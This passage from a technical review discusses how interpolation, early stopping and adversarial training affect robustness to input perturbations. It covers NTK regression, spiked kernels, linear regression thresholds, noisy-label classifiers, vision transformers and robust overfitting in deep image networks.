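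As $t$ goes to infinity, the exponential vanishes and the formula becomes that of the minimum-norm interpolator. At time $t$, training has fitted a share $1-e^{-t\kappa/n}$ of the labels' component along an eigenvector of $K$ with eigenvalue $\kappa$. By time 5, it has fitted 99 per cent of a component with $\kappa/n = 1$ but only 5 per cent of one with $\kappa/n = 0.01$. Smooth patterns in the labels lie along eigenvectors with large eigenvalues, while random noise is spread over all the eigenvectors, so stopping early fits the smooth part of the signal and little of the noise. Stopping at time $t$ has about the same effect as a ridge penalty of $1/t$.

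Suppose the true function has Sobolev smoothness $s$, which for whole numbers means that its derivatives up to order $s$ have a finite mean square. If $s$ is greater than $d/2$ and training stops at time $t^* = n^{(d+1)/(2s+d)}$, the adversarial risk for an attack of radius $\alpha$ is at most a constant times

$$\alpha^{2\min(1,s)} + n^{-2s/(2s+d)} .$$

Hou and colleagues also prove that no estimator has a better worst-case rate. This rate has the same form as Peng and Yang's rate for Hölder functions. No stopping time can remove its first term, which comes from the true function. The stopping time does not depend on $\alpha$, so the same network is close to optimal with and without an attack. However, it depends on $s$, which is rarely known in practice. For unknown $s$, they offer a kernel ridge estimator with an automatically chosen penalty, but its guarantee is weaker by a factor of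 $\log^5 n$.

Hou and colleagues prove a lower bound of order $\log(n\alpha^d)$ for the fully trained network, and the same bound holds at every time after $n^{1+6/d}$. With 1,000 examples in one dimension and $s=1$, the recommended stopping time is about 100, and harm is proven only after $10^{21}$. In five dimensions with $s=3$, the recommended stopping time is about 43, and harm is proven only after about 4 million.

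The theorems do not cover the long interval in between, but the harm almost certainly starts well before its end. The smallest eigenvalue of $K$ is of the order of the distance between the two closest training inputs, so training fits the difference in noise between two nearly identical inputs last, and it fits most other patterns sooner. A rough estimate, based on the typical size of the small eigenvalues, is that training has fitted most of the noise by time $n^{1+1/d}$, which is a million in the one-dimensional example.

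In the experiments, adversarial risk first falls and then rises with training time on all three data sets: a noisy sine curve, a function of five variables and medical records of diabetes patients. The late rise is steep on the sine curve, while the risk levels off on the other two. Hou and colleagues regard both patterns as confirming their lower bound. That is hard to accept in five dimensions, because with 400 examples spread over the cube, fewer than one test input in 1,000 has a training input within 0.05, the largest radius they test. The adversary can therefore almost never move a test input to a noisy training example. The standard risk is also U-shaped, so ordinary overfitting probably accounts for much of the rise.

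They also tried to repair the exact fit after training by predicting at many randomly shifted copies of an input, discarding the most extreme predictions, and averaging the rest. This kept the risk stable on the sine curve but worked poorly on the other two data sets.

### Spikes that fit the noise

In a fixed number of dimensions, an exact fit to noisy labels can be accurate on average only if it is steep. *Mind the spikes* (2023), by Haas and co-authors, proves that benign overfitting is possible there if and only if the estimator's derivatives are large enough. Their constructive result uses kernels that combine a smooth part with a narrow spike. The version that Hou and colleagues analyse is

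$$k_n(x,x') = k_{\text{NTK}}(x,x') + n^{-1/5}\exp\!\big(-n^{3/d}\,\|x-x'\|\big).$$

For 1,000 inputs in one dimension, the spike has a width of $10^{-9}$, but the two closest inputs are typically about $10^{-6}$ apart. Like a ridge penalty, the spike term therefore adds 0.25 to each diagonal entry of the kernel matrix and practically nothing elsewhere. Away from the training inputs, the minimum-norm interpolator of $k_n$ is the ridge estimator of the smooth kernel with $n\lambda = 0.25$. At each training input, it has a spike as high as the ridge estimator's error there.

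The interpolator thus contains an estimator that does not interpolate, and the spikes are all that separates the two. Peng and Yang built exact fits of this shape by hand, whereas here norm minimization produces them. The spikes alone make the adversarial risk diverge. (The introduction of the paper by Hou and colleagues speaks of infinite adversarial risk, but their theorem gives only logarithmic growth.)

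Early stopping helps only if it comes before the spikes form. The theorem again guarantees harm after time $n^{1+6/d}$, but the added diagonal term makes every eigenvalue at least about $n^{-1/5}$. Each spike therefore reaches most of its height by about time $n^{6/5}$, which is roughly 4,000 for 1,000 examples.

In five or more dimensions, the spike's weight seems too small for the claimed accuracy. The small eigenvalues of the smooth kernel's matrix are typically of order $n^{-1/d}$, which is at least $n^{-1/5}$ in those dimensions, so the smooth part, rather than the spike, would fit much of the noise. A larger weight would avoid this without changing the argument about robustness.

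### A radius below which adversarial training fits exactly

In linear regression, training against an adversary often still produces an exact fit, which suggests that exact fitting does not cause fragility in general. *Surprises in adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Zachariah and Schön, 2022) proves that in overparameterized models the minimum-norm interpolator is the solution of adversarial training for every attack radius below some positive threshold. *Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) gives the exact threshold.

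Adversarial training with radius $\alpha$ minimizes

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\big(|r_i| + \alpha\|\theta\|\big)^2, \qquad r_i = y_i - x_i^\top\theta .$$

An exact fit has $r_i = 0$ everywhere and a training risk of $\alpha^2\|\theta\|^2$, so the best exact fit is the shortest one. The remaining question is whether leaving some error could shorten the vector enough to be worthwhile. Write the minimum-norm interpolator as $\hat\theta = X^\top a$, with one weight $a_i$ per training input. For any other vector $\theta$,

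$$\|\hat\theta\|\,\|\theta\| \ \ge\ \hat\theta^\top\theta = a^\top(y-r) = \|\hat\theta\|^2 - a^\top r ,$$

so errors that add up to $E = \sum_i|r_i|$ can shorten the vector by at most $E\max_i|a_i|/\|\hat\theta\|$. This saves at most $\alpha$ times that amount in the attack term, while the errors themselves cost $E/n$ on average. The cost is at least as large as the saving whenever

$$\alpha \ \le\ \bar\alpha = \frac{\|\hat\theta\|}{n\,\max_i|a_i|} .$$

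An average of squares is never smaller than the square of the average, so no vector then has a lower training risk than $\hat\theta$. Ribeiro and colleagues also prove the converse, that the interpolator stops being a solution above the threshold. The result holds for other norms too. For example, when attacks are limited in each coordinate, adversarial training yields the exact fit with the smallest sum of absolute parameter values.

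In the two-parameter example with input $(2,1)$ and label 10, adversarial training returns the exact fit $(4,2)$ when the radius is below a threshold of $\sqrt5 \approx 2.24$, the length of the input, and the zero vector when it is above. Ridge regression moves smoothly between these two solutions and reaches the exact fit only as its penalty goes to zero. With more examples, the exact fit from adversarial training ends at a smaller radius than the one at which the solution becomes zero, but the solution still starts to interpolate abruptly as the radius shrinks.

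The threshold grows with overparameterization. For 250 examples with isotropic inputs and noiseless labels, the formula gives about 0.3 in 500 dimensions, 0.6 in 1,000 and 2.1 in 10,000. Inputs also get longer as dimensions are added, so as a share of the typical input length the threshold rises only from 1.5 to 2.1 per cent and then levels off. Label noise of variance 1 barely changes the threshold, and doubling every label does not change it at all, so it does not measure how much noise the interpolator has absorbed.

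It is also no guarantee for new data. In 1,000 dimensions, an attack radius of 0.4 is below the threshold, and an adversary who may move inputs in any direction produces these risks (calculated here):

| Estimator | Adversarial risk on the training data | Adversarial risk on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum-norm interpolator | 0.04 | 1.07 |
| Interpolator divided by two | 0.34 | 0.97 |
| Always predicting zero | 1.00 | 1.00 |

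The interpolator is the best possible estimator on the attacked training data, but on new data it does worse than an estimator that ignores the input. Its training errors are zero by construction, so the training risk does not reflect the large errors it makes elsewhere. Fitting noise has a similar effect. In the case with 100 examples and 10,000 weak directions, at radius 0.1, which is below the threshold of about 0.12, the noisy interpolator has an adversarial risk of about 0.23 on new inputs, compared with 0.15 for ridge regression with a penalty of 0.3.

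Ribeiro and colleagues do give a bound for new data, and they present it as formalizing the intuition that a larger threshold means a more robust interpolator. The square root of the adversarial risk exceeds the square root of the standard risk by at most

$$\frac{\alpha}{\bar\alpha}\sqrt{\text{training adversarial risk at radius }\bar\alpha} .$$

For an exact fit, the square root equals $\bar\alpha\|\hat\theta\|$, so the threshold cancels and the bound is $\alpha\|\hat\theta\|$. In the simulations, the interpolator becomes more robust as features are added, but the shorter parameter vector is enough to explain this without the threshold. Under coordinatewise attacks, adding features can instead make the interpolator less robust, as Ribeiro and Schön had found.

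Training against an adversary weaker than the threshold thus returns the same vector as gradient descent from zero and adds no robustness. This fits the puzzling experimental finding that the best training radius is not always the test-time attack radius. It also fits Ribeiro and colleagues' error bound for noisy labels under attacks limited in each coordinate. With enough examples, the training radius required by the bound is above the threshold, where the solution no longer interpolates. In an experiment that predicts a wheat trait from 1,000 genetic markers, well-tuned adversarial training clearly beat the interpolator on unaltered data, but the difference nearly disappeared with many more markers.

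Exact fitting never arises if each training step uses a new example. For this case, Sabelli (2026) shows in *Homogenization of ℓ2-Adversarial Training in High-Dimensions* that adversarial training behaves, up to constant factors, like ordinary least squares with a ridge penalty that adapts during training. If adversarial training converges, it converges to a ridge solution.

### Adversarially trained classifiers that fit wrong labels

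Chen and colleagues study benign overfitting in data with two classes centred at $\mu$ and $-\mu$. Inputs deviate from their class centre independently in each coordinate, and a small share $\eta$ of the labels are wrong. They train a linear classifier adversarially until it fits all the training data, and prove that, for a bounded Euclidean attack radius, its adversarial error on new data approaches $\eta$ as the dimension grows. No classifier can be expected to do much better, because the test labels contain the same share of errors.

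The theorem requires at least on the order of $n^2\log n$ dimensions. The length of $\mu$ must grow faster than $d^{1/4}$ but no faster than $\sqrt{d}$, and must stay below a multiple of $\sqrt{d/n}$. With so many dimensions, the training inputs are nearly perpendicular to one another and all have about the same influence on the solution, so the few mislabeled inputs cannot outweigh the many correctly labeled ones. A typical new input lies at a distance of at least order $\|\mu\|^2/\sqrt d$ from the decision boundary. This distance grows with $d$, while the attack radius stays fixed.

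The adversary also cannot exploit the wrong labels by moving an input onto a mislabelled example, because any two inputs are at least about $\sqrt{2d}$ apart. In 200 dimensions, a size used in the experiments, that distance is 20, while the Euclidean attack radius was 0.1. The experiments used 50 training examples, a tenth of them mislabelled. As dimensions were added, the adversarial error fell towards 10 per cent when the length of $\mu$ grew like $d^{0.3}$ or $d^{0.4}$, but eventually rose when the length grew like $d^{0.2}$. The attacks were very weak, however, since at $d^{0.3}$ the centres in 200 dimensions have length 4.9, about 50 times the attack radius.

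Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Benign Overfitting in Adversarial Training for Vision Transformers*, extend the idea to a simplified vision transformer. It has one attention layer, which learns how much weight to give each patch of an image, followed by a fixed linear layer. In their data, one patch contains a signal vector that identifies the class, and all the other patches contain random noise. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the signal's length to the typical length of a noise patch. If $n\rho^2$ is at least a constant and the attack is weak enough, adversarial training drives the robust training loss close to zero, and the robust error on new data is at most

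$$\exp\!\Big(-C\,d\,\rho^2\big(1-\alpha/\|\mu\|\big)^2\Big),$$

where $\alpha$ limits the change to each patch and $\|\mu\|$ is the length of the signal.

Stronger attacks in training stop the attention layer from learning. It keeps giving every patch about the same weight, and the transformer becomes a linear model that needs a stronger signal. Once the attack strength $\alpha$ reaches $\|\mu\|$, no classifier can have a robust error below 25 per cent. In this data model, an attack of $0.71\|\mu\|$ is already enough to make every classifier no better than guessing, because the two signals are perpendicular and an adversary can move both to the point halfway between them.

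In simulations with up to 22 training examples, the boundary between accurate and inaccurate transformers followed the predicted condition on $n\rho^2$. But the "noise" in this data model is irrelevant background that the network could memorize, and none of the labels are wrong, so the result does not show that a transformer can fit wrong labels and stay robust.

### The curse of overparametrization

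Hassani and Javanmard (2022), in *The curse of overparametrization in adversarial training*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion for regression. They study a random-feature model with $p$ hidden neurons. The inputs are isotropic Gaussian, the true function is linear with a parameter vector of length 1, and $p$, $n$ and $d$ grow in proportion. Their exact formula for the adversarial risk after adversarial training closely matches simulations with 300 examples in 100 dimensions.

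Without an attack, the risk is lowest with infinitely many parameters. Under attacks with a Euclidean radius of up to 0.5, with three examples per dimension and noiseless labels, the risk is lowest when the number of parameters is finite and somewhat above the number of examples, and adding more increases it. More data per dimension can strengthen this effect. In one case, with an attack radius of 0.1 and 100 or more examples per dimension, the risk increases with every added parameter. Because extra parameters can increase the risk even without label noise, fitting noise cannot be the only cause.

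For radii of 1 or more, the trained model does worse than always predicting zero, whatever its size. Hassani and Javanmard call this somewhat surprising, but the way they measure risk partly explains it, because an adversary this strong penalizes any model that responds to its input, however well it has learned. At radius 1, the true function itself has an adversarial risk of 1 with noiseless labels, the same as predicting zero. With noise of variance 0.5, its risk is 2.6, compared with 1.5 for predicting zero (calculated here).

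These results do not conflict with the law of robustness, which concerns only models that fit the noise. Hassani and Javanmard question whether a robust model should fit its training data exactly, since a model with few parameters may leave some training error and have a small Lipschitz constant.

The favourable results of Chen and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues depend on a gap between the classes. Hassani and Javanmard's data, a single Gaussian cloud, have no such gap. Neither do the data in Donhauser and colleagues' classification study, so the difference in results does not come only from the contrast between regression and classification. The number of dimensions also matters. It is $n^2$ or more in Chen and colleagues' theorem but only a fixed multiple of $n$ in the two studies without a gap.

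### Robust overfitting in deep networks

Deep image classifiers behave more like the pessimistic models. In *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020) found that long adversarial training makes networks less robust on new images, even as the robust loss on the training images keeps falling. They called this robust overfitting. Long ordinary training doesn't usually reduce ordinary accuracy, so practitioners normally train for as long as they can.

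The table shows each network's lowest robust test error during training and its robust test error at the end. The last column is calculated from the other two. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

| Data set | Limit on the attack | Best robust error | Final robust error | Share of final error that stopping removes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | 8/255 per pixel | 39.0% | 45.6% | 14% |
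| SVHN | Euclidean length 128/255 | 25.2% | 26.4% | 5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 per pixel | 43.2% | 51.4% | 16% |
| CIFAR-10 | Euclidean length 128/255 | 28.4% | 31.1% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | 8/255 per pixel | 71.9% | 78.6% | 9% |
| CIFAR-100 | Euclidean length 128/255 | 56.8% | 62.5% | 9% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 per pixel | 62.7% | 85.5% | 27% |
| ImageNet | Euclidean length 76/255 | 63.0% | 94.8% | 34% |

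Rice and colleagues chose the stopping point by test error, which makes early stopping look slightly better than it is. On CIFAR-10 the best point came just after the first scheduled cut in the learning rate, at epoch 100. Smoother schedules still led to robust overfitting, and none reached as low an error. Robust overfitting therefore begins while the training loss is still falling, before the fit becomes exact.

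Rice and colleagues found that stopping plain adversarial training early eliminated most of the advantage reported for newer training methods of the time. On CIFAR-10, early-stopped plain training had a robust error of 43.2 per cent, almost the same as the 43.4 per cent reported for TRADES. The TRADES result also depended on early stopping. In Rice and colleagues' own run, its error rose from 44.1 to 50.6 per cent by the end of training. Penalising the weights, masking out parts of the training images and blending pairs of images did no better than early stopping. The one exception was training with additional unlabelled images, which gave lower errors at some epochs, although the results varied widely from one epoch to the next.

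Hou and colleagues cite some theoretical support for these findings, a 2025 analysis by Fu and Wang showing that prolonged adversarial training also eventually harms robustness in the NTK regime. But Chen and colleagues point out that their theorem predicts the opposite for their data, so the image results are evidence that photographs do not satisfy the theorem's conditions.

Recent work has proposed many remedies, but most of the evidence for them comes from their inventors:

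- *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) attributes robust overfitting to the training objective. In standard adversarial training the adversary maximizes the same loss that the network minimizes. The proposed alternative lets the adversary aim directly at a wrong classification, by maximizing the negative of the margin. The text claims in one place that this "eliminates robust overfitting" and in another only that it mitigates it. If the stronger claim holds up, long training need not be harmful in itself.
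- *Time-Efficient Evaluation and Enhancement of Adversarial Robustness in Deep Neural Networks* (2025) lists softened labels and small adversarial changes to the weights among the existing remedies, and proposes a common framework for several kinds of overfitting. It distinguishes the gradual decline in robust overfitting from catastrophic overfitting, which occurs when training uses fast one-step attacks. In that case robustness against stronger attacks suddenly drops to almost nothing.
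- *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) reviews earlier experiments and concludes that early stopping and averaging the weights over training only partly solve the problem. Among the suspected causes it names the memorization of training examples that are hard to classify robustly.

### The fragility that early stopping leaves

In the table, early stopping removes between 5 and 34 per cent of the final robust error. On CIFAR-10 with attacks limited per pixel, it lowers the error by 8.2 percentage points, to 43.2 per cent. The remaining error is not the result of training too long. Not all of it is fragility either, because it includes images that the network gets wrong without any attack.

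Peng and Yang's network for predicting the fuel economy of cars had the same problem after ordinary training. Stopping at epoch 30 instead of epoch 1,000 cut the adversarial error by more than half, but that error was still more than twice the error on unaltered inputs.

In the theory of Hou and colleagues, the error that remains after stopping at the right time is unavoidable, because the true function changes over the range of inputs the adversary can reach. This may explain part of the error for the cars, since their fuel economy depends on their weight. It cannot explain much of the error for photographs, since people still recognize the object after a change of 8/255 per pixel.

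A shortage of data is a more plausible reason. More and colleagues note that robust learning can require far more labelled examples than ordinary learning, even in simple models, and the gains that Rice and colleagues saw with unlabelled images also suggest that data is short. Large and carefully designed networks also typically reach much higher robust accuracy than compact ones under the same adversarial training, according to *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation*. But Rice and colleagues found that changing the size of a network does not prevent robust overfitting, so training still has to stop early for a larger network to keep its advantage.
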